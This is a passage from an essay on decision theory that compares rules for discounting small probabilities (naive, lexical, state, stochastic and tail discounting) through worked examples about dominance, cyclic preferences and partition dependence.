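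She can't merge all the outcomes, because she would then have a single bin with probability 1, whose average is the prospect's ordinary expected value, and she would ignore nothing. Merging only until a bin is just probable enough also goes wrong. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* sets the threshold at one in a million and offers an agent two gambles in exchange for one sure unit of utility. Each gamble has two prizes, each with a probability of one in 1.5 million. The prizes are ten million and nine million units in one gamble, and ten million units and one unit in the other.

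Merging each pair gives a probability of about 1.3 in a million, which is high enough to count. The gamble with two large prizes is worth about 12.7 units and the gamble with one large prize about 6.7, so the agent would take either over the sure unit. But she had decided to ignore the second gamble's only large prize, and it counts now only because she has averaged it with a trivial prize.

The post therefore adds a tolerance, so that the agent may merge payoffs only if they are close enough together, such as within 1,000 units of each other or within a factor of ten. In the extra-dollar case, under either tolerance, the agent merges the two prizes into a 0.015 chance of $1,000,000.50, and the value returns to $15,000.0075, which is the expected value.

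It is unclear who should set the width of the tolerance, and the two tolerances already give different values for the gamble with two large prizes. The factor-of-ten tolerance merges the prizes of ten million and nine million, which makes the gamble worth 12.7 units. The prizes are more than 1,000 units apart, so the 1,000-unit tolerance keeps them separate and the gamble is worth nothing.

A tolerance of a factor of ten also makes the agent's choices depend on where the utility scale starts. She refuses to swap a sure unit for the gamble with one large prize. Adding 100 million units to every possible result of both options changes the gamble's results to 110,000,000, 100,000,001 and 100,000,000, which are all within a factor of ten of each other. They merge into one bin, so she values the gamble at its full expected value and accepts the swap, even though both options improved by the same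 amount.

A fixed distance avoids that problem, but a one-dollar change in a prize can still determine whether the gamble is worth anything. Suppose the tolerance is $1,000 and half of the winning cases in the extra-dollar gamble pay $1,001,000. They merge with the million-dollar cases, and the gamble is worth $15,007.50. If the larger prize is one dollar higher, the two outcomes no longer merge. Each then has a probability of only 0.0075, so the gamble is worth nothing again.

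Even a fixed width doesn't settle where each bin begins. Suppose a gamble has four prizes, spaced $900 apart from $1,000,000 up, each with a probability of 0.006. With a threshold of 0.01 and a tolerance of $1,000, an agent can pair the lowest two and the highest two. Both pairs then count, and the gamble is worth about $24,000. She can instead pair the middle two, which leaves the lowest and the highest each below the threshold and makes the gamble worth about $12,200. The rule allows both groupings, so the gamble's value again depends on how she divides up the same possibilities.

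*Some thoughts on fanaticism* concedes that its approach fails for a prospect with two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times larger than the one before. A tolerance of a factor of ten merges none of them, and a threshold of one in a million excludes them all. It argues that no theory handles such a prospect well, because the expected value is many orders of magnitude away from almost every result. That is a reasonable defence of the extreme case, but it doesn't apply to the four prizes above, which are close together and give their gamble an unremarkable expected value.

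In the comments under the post, a reader asks how decisions should be grouped. Someone will travel 250 miles by car and 250 by bicycle, and the risk of death is below the threshold for each but not for both together. If she treats wearing a seatbelt and wearing a helmet as separate decisions, the reader sees no reason not to divide the driving further, into main roads and side roads. If she treats them together, the threshold that governs her actual decisions becomes far smaller than the one she chose. The author answers that she should group all the decisions that might kill her. The reader suggests that extending the grouping to everyone's decisions and every kind of harm would in practice lead back to expected utility theory. Widening the grouping of payoffs has the same effect, since a width of zero gives naive discounting and an unlimited width gives expected utility.

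### When nobody disputes the list

Naive discounting can go wrong even when the possible payoffs are so few and far apart that every sensible principle gives the same list of outcomes.

Kosonen's simplest example compares a prospect that pays $1,000,000 in one improbable state and nothing otherwise with a prospect that pays nothing in any state. If the improbable state falls below the threshold, the agent ignores the prize and is indifferent between the two. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every state and better in some possible state. Kosonen supports the principle by quoting the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, who argues that we compare prospects because we care about how things turn out. If one option is sure to turn out better than another, he reasons, we already know what the comparison was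 supposed to tell us.

An obvious repair is to let improbable outcomes break ties. Kosonen calls this lexical discounting, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The agent first compares EU_pd(X) with EU_pd(Y). If they are equal, she compares the ordinary expected utilities, with nothing left out. Improbable outcomes therefore never outweigh a difference among the probable ones, but the million-dollar prospect now beats the empty one. Kosonen remarks that it is slightly misleading to call this discounting to zero, because small probabilities still count for something.

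Lexical discounting doesn't help with the extra dollar, because $15,000 and $0 are not tied. Kosonen gives a case where lexical discounting fails even though the payoffs are far apart. The threshold is 0.03, again implausibly high, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| A pays | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
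| B pays | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays the same as A in three states and $90 more in state 2, so B is better by statewise dominance. Its ordinary expected value is also higher, at $6.90 against $6.00.

Option A gives $10 with probability 0.50, $100 with probability 0.01, and nothing with probability 0.49. The agent drops the $100 outcome and rescales the remaining probabilities, so she values A at 10 × 0.50/0.99, or about $5.05. Option B gives $10 with probability 0.49, $100 with probability 0.02, and nothing with probability 0.49. She again drops the $100 outcome and values B at 10 × 0.49/0.98, or $5. She therefore prefers A without needing the tie-breaker.

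The reversal comes from the rescaling. When the agent ignores the $100 in A, she spreads the probability of state 3 over states 1, 2 and 4. When she ignores it in B, she spreads the probability of states 2 and 3 over states 1 and 4. As a result, the chance of getting nothing rises to 0.50 for B but only to about 0.495 for A.

Rescaling has the same effect as treating every ignored state as if it paid the average of the states that count. Under A, state 2 pays $10 and counts as $10. Under B it pays $100, which is too improbable to count, so the agent treats it as if it paid the average of $5. Raising the payment from $10 to $100 therefore halves what it contributes. In general, raising a payoff to a level that is too improbable to count lowers the score if the original payoff was above the average, and raises the score if it was below.

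Ignoring the same states for both options would remove this particular reversal, because state 2 currently counts for A but not for B. Leaving out the rescaling would not remove it, since ignored states would then count as if they paid nothing, and the agent would value A at $5.00 and B at $4.90. Merging neighbours would not remove it either, unless the tolerance were wide enough to treat $10 and $100 as neighbours.

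### Dominance as a separate rule

Monton would respond to such violations by adding the dominance principle mentioned earlier to discounting as a separate rule. Kosonen reports that he also argues that the violations shouldn't count specially against discounting, because expected utility theory violates statewise dominance too. Suppose a ticket pays a prize only if the ideal dart hits one exact point. The dart could hit that point, but the probability is zero, so the ticket has the same expected utility as no ticket. Kosonen agrees that expected utility theory has this problem. It can avoid the violation only by giving up Continuity, the axiom that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

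The comparison with the dart gives Monton less support than he needs. In that case expected utility theory only ranks a better option equal to a worse one, whereas an agent who follows naive or lexical discounting ranks the worse option higher when she prefers A to B. Expected utility theory never ranks a worse option higher in this way, because an option that is at least as good in every state has at least as high a probability-weighted sum.

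Beckstead and Thomas describe the added dominance principle as a way of breaking ties, but A and B don't tie, so the agent still chooses A. She could instead let dominance override the discounted values. That gives the right answer for A and B, but it makes her preferences cyclic. If she is also offered a sure $5.02, she prefers A to the sure money, because A is worth 5.05, and the sure money to B, because B is worth only 5. Dominance doesn't change either preference. A and B might each pay $10 or nothing, so neither dominates the sure money or is dominated by it. But she prefers B to A, by dominance.

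An overriding rule also stops working as soon as the better option has any drawback, as the devil's offer with a moment's headache showed. Here the drawback can be as improbable as the advantage. If B pays $99.99 instead of $100 in state 3, it no longer dominates A, and its discounted value is still 5, so the agent prefers A again. She gives up a 0.01 chance of $90 more for a 0.01 chance of one cent more. She can't defend this by saying that the $90 is too improbable to matter, because the cent is just as improbable.

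Barrington describes a choice in which neither option comes close to dominating the other. A surgeon can treat a patient's severe depression with either of two brain implants. Depending on the patient's genes, which the surgeon can't determine, either only the first implant would cure her or only the second would, and each possibility has a probability of 0.499. There is also a 0.002 probability that whichever implant is used malfunctions and paralyses her from the waist down, in which case the second would still cure her depression but the first would not. If the surgeon ignores the malfunction, the two implants are equally good. But the second is clearly better, because it is just as likely to work if there is no malfunction and would also cure her depression if there is one.

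Dominance doesn't favour the second implant, because the first is better for a patient whose genes suit it. If paralysis has a finite disvalue, lexical discounting breaks the tie in favour of the second implant. But Barrington is discussing agents with absolute duties and treats the paralysis as infinitely bad. Both implants then have an expected value of minus infinity, so lexical discounting leaves them tied.

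## Does it help to ignore improbable states instead of improbable outcomes?

The agent ranked A above B, although B dominates A, because she counted state 2 for A and ignored it for B. She could avoid this by applying the threshold to states, so that she ignores the same states for both options.

Kosonen calls this state discounting. The agent drops every state with a probability below t and averages each option's utilities over the states that remain:

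EU_pd(X) = [Σ p(s) × u(X, s)] / [Σ p(s)].

Both sums include only states s whose probability p(s) is at least t, and u(X, s) is the utility of X's outcome in state s. If two options tie, she compares their ordinary expected utilities, as in lexical discounting.

State discounting differs from the earlier rules in how it treats state 2, where B pays more than A. A pays $10 in both state 1 and state 2, so that outcome has a total probability of 0.50, and a rule that ignores improbable outcomes keeps it. But state 2 has a probability of 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.03, so state discounting drops it, along with state 3. In the two states that remain, A and B both pay either $10 or nothing, so each is worth $5. The tie-breaker then favours B, which has the higher ordinary expected value.

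This works for any pair in which one option dominates the other, as long as the cutoff leaves at least one state. The dominating option does at least as well in each remaining state, and the agent gives those states the same weights for both options, so the dominating option's average can't be lower. If its only advantage lies in states that she ignores, the averages are equal, and she breaks the tie by comparing ordinary expected utilities, which favours the dominating option.

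### Which states?

The agent still has to list the states before she can compare their probabilities with t. If she includes the results of enough irrelevant coin tosses in the descriptions of the states, every state's probability falls below t. Kosonen calls this the State Individuation Problem. The natural solution is again to use utilities, and to count two possibilities as the same state if each option under comparison yields the same utility in both. This stops Boris from separating "veers east" from "veers west".

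One old difficulty returns, since every state may still fall below the threshold, as with the ideal dart.

States can also become improbable more easily than outcomes do. Suppose that t is 0.03 and an agent compares two gambles, each of which pays one of ten different prizes depending on the roll of its own ten-sided die. Every prize has a probability of 0.1, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes would keep them all. But a state must specify what both gambles pay, so there are 100 states, one for each combination of the two dice. Each has a probability of 0.01, so state discounting ignores them all.

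Grouping by utility also makes the list of states depend on which options the agent compares. She could compare them two at a time, all at once, or each with doing nothing. Kosonen calls these methods pairwise, set-dependent and baseline state discounting.

### Two options at a time

Kosonen tests the pairwise version on three options, using a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 0.02. She calls the options A, B and C, but they have descriptive names here because A and B already refer to another pair.

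| Number | Probability | Two-number ticket | Sure $10 | One-number ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3–100 | 0.98 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

The agent groups the numbers afresh for each pair:

| Pair | States | Values over the states that count | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-number ticket and sure $10 | 1–2 (0.02); 3–100 (0.98) | $20 and $10 | Two-number ticket |
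| Sure $10 and one-number ticket | 1 (0.01, ignored); 2–100 (0.99) | $10 and $1 | Sure $10 |
| One-number ticket and two-number ticket | 1 (0.01, ignored); 2 (0.01, ignored); 3–100 (0.98) | $1 and $0 | One-number ticket |

In Kosonen's notation, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This violates Acyclicity, the principle that if someone prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on down to Xₙ, she doesn't prefer Xₙ to X₁. Without a cutoff, her preferences wouldn't form a circle, because the expected values are $20 for the two-number ticket, $10.99 for the one-number ticket and $10 for the sure money.

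The problem arises because the agent groups numbers 1 and 2 differently in different comparisons. When it compares the two-number ticket with the sure $10, the numbers form a single state, because each option pays the same on 1 as on 2. The probability of that state just reaches the threshold. The one-number ticket pays differently on 1 and 2, so in any comparison that includes that ticket, they belong to different states, and the probability of number 1 falls below the threshold.

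If all three options are available, the agent has no favourite, since for each option there is another she prefers. She can also be exploited. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes the usual argument that someone with cyclic preferences may pay for a series of trades and end up with what she had at the start. The argument goes back to a 1955 article by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. Here an agent who holds the two-number ticket would pay up to $1 to swap it for the one-number ticket, then up to $9 to swap that for the sure $10, and then up to $10 to get the two-number ticket back. If she judges each trade separately, one full cycle can cost her almost $20.

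In an appendix to the sixth chapter of her thesis, Kosonen finds the same pattern in a choice between charities, with a threshold of 2%. One donation saves two lives from malaria and leaves the probability of a global catastrophe at 5%. Another saves nobody now but lowers that probability to 3%. A mixed programme saves one life and lowers it to 4%.

| Pair | Difference in the risk of catastrophe | Preferred donation |
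|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction and malaria | 2 points, which counts | Risk reduction |
| Malaria and mixed programme | 1 point, ignored | Malaria, by two lives to one |
| Mixed programme and risk reduction | 1 point, ignored | Mixed programme, by one life to none |

Kosonen divides these states by whether the donation makes a difference to the catastrophe, not by utility, so the cycle isn't peculiar to grouping by utilities. It arises because two differences that are each too improbable to count can add up to one that does count. The agent moves from risk reduction to the mixed programme and then to malaria, each time ignoring the loss of one percentage point of safety. When the agent compares risk reduction with malaria directly, the loss is two percentage points, which is enough to count.

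A defender might accept the cycle. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases. But an agent facing all three tickets still needs to choose one, and the pairwise rule doesn't determine which.

Another defence is that anyone who resists tiny chances of enormous value has to give up something. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that we cannot resist them in full generality while also accepting acyclicity, a minimal dominance principle, and the principle that there is always a better and a worse outcome. Cibinel's dilemma between fanatical verdicts and cyclic preferences supports the same conclusion. But these results do little to excuse the cycle among the tickets, because the largest prize there is $1,000 and the agent could avoid the cycle by maximizing expected value without any enormous prize determining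 her choice.

### Everything on offer at once

Set-dependent state discounting removes the cycle from any single choice. The agent groups possibilities into states by what all the available options yield, then ignores the same improbable states when evaluating each option. With all three options on offer, there are three states: number 1, number 2, and numbers 3 to 100. Only the last is probable enough to count. The sure $10 therefore ranks first, the one-number ticket second with $1, and the two-number ticket last with nothing.

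If only the sure $10 and the two-number ticket are available, however, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state again, and she chooses the two-number ticket. Adding the one-number ticket makes her switch to the sure $10, even though she doesn't want the new ticket and it tells her nothing about which number will come up. Kosonen names two principles that this breaks:

- Contraction Consistency. If an agent may choose X from a set of options, she may also choose X from any smaller part of that set that includes it. She may choose the sure $10 from all three options, but not when the two-number ticket is the only alternative.
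- Strong Expansion Consistency. Suppose an agent may choose X from a set that includes Y. If the set grows and she may choose Y from it, she may still choose X. She may choose the two-number ticket from the pair, and she may choose the sure $10 from all three, but she may no longer choose the two-number ticket.

The first of these failures was unavoidable once the pairwise comparisons formed a cycle. When there are only two options, the set-dependent rule is the same as the pairwise rule. So whichever of the three options the agent picks, she would reject it if the only alternative were the option that beats it. As Kosonen notes, any rule that satisfies Contraction Consistency therefore also satisfies Acyclicity.

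Barrington's clinician similarly reversed her preference when a new batch of vaccine arrived, but in that case the discounter had moved the threshold. Here the threshold stays at 0.02, and the new option splits states into less probable ones. Adding an option can split states but cannot merge them, so the agent ignores more as the number of options grows.

Adding another nearly worthless option can reverse the choice again. Suppose the new ticket pays one hundredth of a cent if number 1 comes up, two hundredths for number 2, and so on. Each number is now a separate state with a probability of 0.01, so the agent ignores all 100. If she lowers the threshold enough to count any of them, she counts them all and goes back to the two-number ticket because it has the highest expected value.

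An agent could almost always make small bets of this kind with a friend. If she lists everything she could do, she divides the states so finely that the cutoff excludes them all. If she leaves the bets out, her choice can still depend on how she describes the situation, because it depends on which of her available options she lists, and grouping by utilities was supposed to prevent that.

### Bets on a state that the agent ignores

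Even when everyone agrees on the states, ignoring one affects every option whose result depends on it. Barrington imagines someone who has promised not to play the trumpet while his housemate Leonard is at home. Leonard sleeps at home on one randomly chosen night a year, so the probability that he is there tonight is 1/365. The trumpeter ignores states with probabilities below 1/350 and concludes that he may play.

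A billionaire friend then offers the agent a bet that wins him $1 billion if Leonard is home and loses him one cent if not. The bet is worth about $2.7 million in expectation, but the agent has ruled out the state in which he wins. He therefore regards it as a certain loss of a cent and refuses.

Barrington considers letting the threshold vary from act to act, so that the possibility that Leonard is home counts when the agent evaluates the bet but not when he evaluates playing. Barrington objects with a case in which one act combines the two. The friend offers a gold trumpet and a silver one, and playing the gold one also means accepting the bet. If the agent ignores the possibility that Leonard is home, playing the gold trumpet costs him a cent and brings nothing in return. If he counts it, playing the gold trumpet carries a chance of breaking his promise, which he regards as infinitely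 bad. Either way he prefers the silver trumpet, even though the gold one differs only by adding an excellent bet.

The argument works without infinite values. Barrington notes that the agent also prefers the silver trumpet if he puts his duty first and uses money only to break ties. But keeping the promise must outrank any sum of money. If breaking it were only as bad as losing a few thousand dollars, counting the state would favour the gold trumpet by a wide margin. By contrast, the refusal of the simple bet doesn't depend on how bad it is to break the promise.

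### Each option against doing nothing

Baseline state discounting also lets the ignored states differ between options, but it keeps the threshold fixed. The agent compares each option separately with a status quo, usually doing nothing, and groups possibilities by what that option and the status quo yield. Each option's score doesn't depend on the other available options, so there are no cycles and adding a new option can't reverse the ranking of the old ones.

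The drawback is that the rule ranks A above B again. In Kosonen's example, a random number from 1 to 100 determines what A and B pay. Both pay $10 on numbers 1 to 49, $100 on number 51 and nothing on numbers 52 to 100. On number 50, A pays $10 and B pays $100. Doing nothing always pays nothing.

| | $10 | $100 | Nothing | Value with t = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–50 (0.50) | 51 (0.01, ignored) | 52–100 (0.49) | about $5.05 |
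| B | 1–49 (0.49) | 50–51 (0.02, ignored) | 52–100 (0.49) | $5.00 |

Number 50 counts for A but not for B, which is the mismatch that state discounting was meant to remove. Whenever the status quo has the same utility in every state, it adds no distinctions between states, so each state corresponds to exactly one utility level of the option. Baseline state discounting then gives the same verdicts as lexical discounting with outcomes grouped by utility.

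The same failure can involve much larger stakes. In another of Kosonen's examples, humanity will last a billion years unless a space programme extends its lifespan. One programme gives a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The other gives a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. They differ only in one event, with a probability of 1%, in which the first programme gives humanity three billion more years than the second. An agent with a threshold just above 2% ignores the five-billion-year possibilities in both. Leaving aside a small cost that is the same for both, she values the first programme at about 1.03 billion years and the second at about 1.04 billion, so she picks the second, even though it does worse.

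### The extra dollar again

This example, which isn't from Kosonen's thesis, shows how the three versions handle the extra dollar. The threshold is 0.01. The plain gamble offers a 0.015 chance of $1,000,000 and otherwise nothing. The improved gamble pays one dollar more in half of the winning cases. The agent can also take a sure $100.

On the pairwise version, her preferences run in a circle:

1. She prefers the sure $100 to the improved gamble. The two kinds of win are different states with a probability of 0.0075 each, so she ignores both, and the improved gamble is worth nothing.
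2. She prefers the improved gamble to the plain gamble. She again ignores both kinds of win, so the gambles tie at nothing, and the extra dollar breaks the tie.
3. She prefers the plain gamble to the sure $100. All the wins now form one state with a probability of 0.015, so the gamble is worth $15,000.

Someone could use this circle to take $14,000 from her. Starting with the sure $100, she would pay $14,000 for the plain gamble, swap it for the improved gamble for free, and then swap that for the sure $100, again for free. She would end up with the same $100 but $14,000 poorer. The second step involves the tie-breaker, but her preferences would still be intransitive without it. She would be indifferent between the two gambles, yet prefer the plain gamble to the sure $100 and the sure $100 to the improved gamble.

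The set-dependent version gives a single answer when all three options are available. She ignores both kinds of win and takes the sure $100. She would have taken the plain gamble if the improved one had not been on offer, so adding a better gamble makes her reject both. On the baseline version, she values the plain gamble at $15,000, the sure money at $100 and the improved gamble at nothing. That ranking has no cycle, but it puts the improved gamble below the plain one even though the improved gamble dominates it.

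### Two coins

The pairwise and set-dependent versions rank A and B correctly when one random number determines both payoffs. In a case Kosonen calls Two Coins, each option has the same probabilities of the same payoffs as before, but a separate coin determines each option's payoff. Each coin pays $10 if it lands heads, nothing if it lands tails and $100 if it lands on its edge. The coin for A has probabilities of 0.50 for heads, 0.49 for tails and 0.01 for the edge. The coin for B has probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

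A state now has to say how both coins land. If the tosses are independent, the nine states have these probabilities:

| | Second coin heads (B pays $10) | Second coin tails (B pays $0) | Second coin on edge (B pays $100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coin heads (A pays $10)** | 0.2450 | 0.2450 | 0.0100 |
| **First coin tails (A pays $0)** | 0.2401 | 0.2401 | 0.0098 |
| **First coin on edge (A pays $100)** | 0.0049 | 0.0049 | 0.0002 |

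With the threshold at 0.03, the agent ignores every state in which either coin lands on its edge. The four remaining states have a total probability of 0.9702. After rescaling, the two states where the first coin lands heads have a probability of about 0.2525 each, and the two where it lands tails have about 0.2475 each. A pays $10 in both states where the first coin lands heads, so it is worth about $5.05. B pays $10 in one heads state and one tails state, so it is worth $5, and the agent prefers A.

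These values are the same as under naive discounting. The coins are independent, so supposing that the second coin doesn't land on its edge doesn't change the probabilities for the first. Ignoring the edge states therefore has the same effect as dropping the $100 outcome from each option separately.

The verdict violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if, for every level of outcome, it gives at least as high a probability of doing at least that well, and for some level it gives a higher probability. A and B both give a 0.51 chance of at least $10, but B gives a 0.02 chance of at least $100, while A gives a 0.01 chance.

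When a single number settled both options, the same agent preferred B. Each option still has the same payoffs and probabilities, but the two options' payoffs now line up differently, so the agent may win $100 from A while B pays nothing. Kosonen concludes that, on these versions, the value of a prospect depends not only on its outcomes and their probabilities but also on which states lead to which outcomes and how probable those states are.

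### Should it matter how the options line up?

A defender could say that the correlation between options should matter. When one number settles both options, choosing B can't turn out worse than choosing A, but with two coins it can, since the first may land heads and the second tails. Some established theories of choice also allow correlation to matter. In the regret theory of the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, a person compares what she gets in each state with what she would have got from the option she turned down. Such preferences can be cyclic too, and in *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2018) applies to them, among other models, a method for inferring what people truly prefer from inconsistent choices.

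But an agent who pays attention to how the two coins line up still has no reason to prefer A. In the table, B pays more than A with probability 0.2599, and A pays more than B with probability 0.2548. B is also ahead by $90 or more about twice as often as A is. A's only advantage is that it is ahead by exactly $10 slightly more often, with probability 0.2450 against 0.2401. If larger regrets weigh more than smaller ones, this can't make up for B's advantage in the large differences.

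Regret also fits badly with state discounting in the ticket case. When the agent compares the two tickets, she would have most to regret in state number 2, where the two-number ticket pays $999 more, but she ignores that state. The defence therefore shows at most that a good theory might depend on more than the probabilities of outcomes. It doesn't support ignoring the improbable states, which is what reverses the ranking of A and B.

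In a footnote, Kosonen mentions another repair, in which the agent first discards any option that another available option dominates, statewise or stochastically, and then applies the cutoff to the rest. She would then choose B over A in every version of the case. Kosonen thinks this looks ad hoc, though some people may find the better fit with intuition worth the added complexity. The repair also leaves the cycle among the tickets in place. Neither ticket dominates the other, and the sure $10 neither dominates nor is dominated by either ticket, so the agent discards nothing at the first step.

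## How do stochastic and tail discounting remove dependence on the partition?

Naive and state discounting compare the threshold with the probability of a single cell, which shrinks when someone splits the cell. Stochastic and tail discounting use the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, or at least as badly, and splitting cells doesn't change that probability. In the urn of 100 balls, the chance of winning $200 or more is 0.02. An agent can list balls 1 and 2 together or separately, or record which hand draws them, but the parts still add up to 0.02 because each one pays at least $200.

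Tail discounting comes from Beckstead and Thomas, and Kosonen works out both stochastic and tail discounting in detail in chapter 4 of her thesis. In the basic form of both rules, an option's score does not depend on the alternatives. As in lexical discounting, ordinary expected utility breaks ties.

### Stochastic discounting

The agent first fixes a zero that separates gains from losses, which could be the status quo or some neutral total. She then works upwards through the possible gains:

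1. She multiplies the smallest gain by the probability of gaining at least that much.
2. She takes the next gain, multiplies the increase over the previous one by the probability of gaining at least the higher amount, and adds the result.
3. She continues until that probability falls below t, and ignores all further increases.
4. She treats the losses in the same way, from the smallest to the largest, and adds their negative total to the total for the gains.

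Write P(X ≥ u) for the probability that prospect X yields a utility of u or more. Suppose the possible gains are u₁ < u₂ < … and uₘ is the largest gain for which P(X ≥ uₘ) is at least t. The gains then contribute

P(X ≥ u₁) × u₁ + P(X ≥ u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + P(X ≥ uₘ) × (uₘ − uₘ₋₁).

If the chance of gaining anything at all is below t, the gains contribute nothing.

In the urn, with a threshold of 0.015, the agent ignores only the step from $200 to $300. The chance of winning at least $10 is 0.50, so the urn is worth 0.50 × 10 + 0.02 × 190 = $8.80, compared with an expected value of $9.80.

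Kosonen points out that the agent can get the same number by treating every gain above uₘ as if it were uₘ, treating extreme losses likewise, and then calculating expected utility as usual. Here the $300 prize counts as $200. A naive discounter supposes that ball 1 won't come out, whereas a stochastic discounter accepts that it might and ignores only the last $100 of the prize.

Statisticians use a similar device, the winsorised mean, to stop a few extreme values from dominating an average. They replace the most extreme values in a sample with the nearest remaining values. Stochastic discounting, by contrast, moves results only towards zero, so if every possible result is a gain, it leaves the smallest one unchanged.

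### Tail discounting

Tail discounting doesn't need a zero point. The agent orders the possible results from worst to best, removes a probability of t from each end, and averages what is left. If removing all of a result's probability would bring the total removed from that end above t, she removes only enough to reach t.

To state this exactly, let q(r) be the utility at position r in the ordering, where r runs from 0 at the worst end to 1 at the best. Formally, q(r) is the lowest utility u for which P(X ≤ u) is at least r. Statisticians call q the quantile function, and q(½) is the median. The tail score is the average of q between t and 1 − t:

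T(X) = [1/(1 − 2t)] × ∫ q(r) dr, with r running from t to 1 − t.

The threshold must be below ½, or nothing would be left to average.

In the urn, with t at 0.015, the agent removes 0.015 from the chance of getting nothing. At the other end, she removes all of the 0.01 chance of $300 and half of the 0.01 chance of $200. That leaves 0.005 × 200 + 0.48 × 10 = 5.80, which she divides by 0.97 to get about $5.98.

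Tail discounting uses a trimmed mean, the kind of average some sports use when they discard the judges' highest and lowest marks. Financial risk managers call this calculation range value at risk. Beckstead and Thomas credit the philosopher Lara Buchak with a similar suggestion, which she made in 2013 about the St. Petersburg game but did not endorse. Their version differs from hers in letting the extreme results break ties instead of giving them no weight.

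### Why splitting makes no difference

The tail score depends only on how probable each level of utility is:

1. P(X ≤ u) is the total probability of all the cells with a utility of u or less.
2. When the agent splits a cell, the parts have the same utility as the whole, and their probabilities add up to that of the whole. So P(X ≤ u) stays the same for every u.
3. The function q depends only on these probabilities, so it stays the same too.
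4. The score depends only on q and t, so it can't change.

The same argument applies to the stochastic score, which uses only P(X ≥ u) for gains and P(X ≤ u) for losses. The agent doesn't need a principle for deciding which results count as the same outcome. If she lists the 48 balls that pay $10 separately, the first adds a step of $10 and the other 47 add steps of zero.

This may seem to conflict with the earlier finding that, if weights can't be negative, only weights proportional to probability survive splitting. But that finding concerned weights that depend only on a cell's own probability, and here the weight also depends on the probability of doing better. Suppose that a cell has probability p, that the chance of doing better is a, and that the rule gives the cell a weight of r(a + p) − r(a), where r is some function that turns probabilities into weights. If the agent splits the cell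 into parts with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the weights of the parts are

[r(a + p₁) − r(a)] + [r(a + p₁ + p₂) − r(a + p₁)] = r(a + p) − r(a).

The middle terms cancel for any function r. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory has this structure, with r representing the agent's attitude to risk, and Beckstead and Thomas show that tail discounting is an extreme form of it. For tail discounting, r is 0 up to t, rises in a straight line to 1 at 1 − t, and stays at 1 after that. For the gains in stochastic discounting, r(p) is 0 when p is below t and equals p otherwise.

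Several of the cases that defeated the other rules now have stable answers:

| Case | Threshold | Expected value | Stochastic score | Tail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn | 0.015 | $9.80 | $8.80 | $5.98 |
| Pruss's lottery, from −$1 to $999 | 0.01 | $499 | $498.95 | $499 |
| Random fraction of a happy year | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49995 | 0.5 |
| Boris fires (100 deaths) | 0.003 | −390.04 | −390.04 | −90.61 |
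| Doris fires (99 or 101 deaths) | 0.003 | −390.04 | −386.04 | −89.61 |

Doris can no longer ignore her two possible accidents, because the chance that she kills at least 99 people is 0.004, which is above the threshold. Stochastic discounting treats the accident with 101 deaths as one with 99. Tail discounting removes 0.003 of probability from the bad end, which leaves a 0.001 chance of 99 deaths. Firing scores below zero under both methods, so neither commander is permitted to fire.

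In Pruss's lottery, the scores stay the same if number 999 pays ten million dollars instead of $999. The agent no longer has to decide whether to start dropping numbers from the top or the bottom.

Under either rule, Morris may still fire his missile, because its 0.0029 chance of killing 100 people is below his threshold of 0.003. Anyone who thinks this chance is too high to ignore is objecting to that threshold. But offering him 400 different prizes no longer reverses the verdict, because the prizes split the good results without changing the chance of a result as bad as 100 deaths.

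### A and B again

In the case where lexical discounting failed, the threshold is 0.03. A gives a 0.50 chance of $10 and a 0.01 chance of $100, while B gives a 0.49 chance of $10 and a 0.02 chance of $100.

Both options give a 0.51 chance of at least $10, and for both the chance of $100 is below the threshold. Under stochastic discounting, both therefore score 0.51 × 10 = 5.10. In the one state where B pays more than A, B's $100 counts as $10, whereas it counted as $5 under lexical discounting.

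Under tail discounting, the agent removes 0.03 from the chance of getting nothing, which leaves 0.46. She also removes 0.03 from the top of each option: the 0.01 chance of $100 and 0.02 of the chance of $10 from A, and the 0.02 chance of $100 and 0.01 of the chance of $10 from B. Each option then has a 0.48 chance of $10 left, so both score 4.80/0.94, or about 5.11. The tie goes to B, which has the higher ordinary expected value.

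This result depends on removing exactly the same probability from every option. In their simplest statement of the rule, Beckstead and Thomas call a payoff extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold, and they average the rest. Taken literally, this drops only the $100 prize from each option. The agent then divides by the remaining probability, 0.99 for A and 0.98 for B, and again values A more highly, at 5.05 against 5 for B. Beckstead and Thomas say in a footnote that a payoff at the edge of a tail should fall partly inside it, and Kosonen builds this into her exact statement. The divisor is then 1 − 2t for every option.

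The rules give the same scores in Two Coins, where a separate coin determines each option's payoff. They use only the probabilities of each option's own payoffs, so it doesn't matter which payoffs of the two options occur together.

### The extra dollar again

Under lexical discounting, adding a dollar to half of the winning cases made a $15,000 gamble worthless. With the threshold still at 0.01, stochastic discounting scores both the plain and the improved gamble at $15,000. The agent counts the million dollars because each gamble has a 0.015 chance of paying at least that much, and ignores the extra dollar because its chance is only 0.0075.

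Under tail discounting, the agent removes a probability of 0.01 from the top of each gamble. In the improved gamble, this removes all the wins of $1,000,001 and a third of the wins of $1,000,000. Both gambles are left with a 0.005 chance of $1,000,000, so each has a value of 5,000/0.98, or about $5,102. The tiebreaker then favours the improved gamble under both rules.

Small changes in the payoffs have only small effects on the tail score. If prospect Y results from changing each payoff of X by at most d, the tail scores of X and Y differ by at most d.

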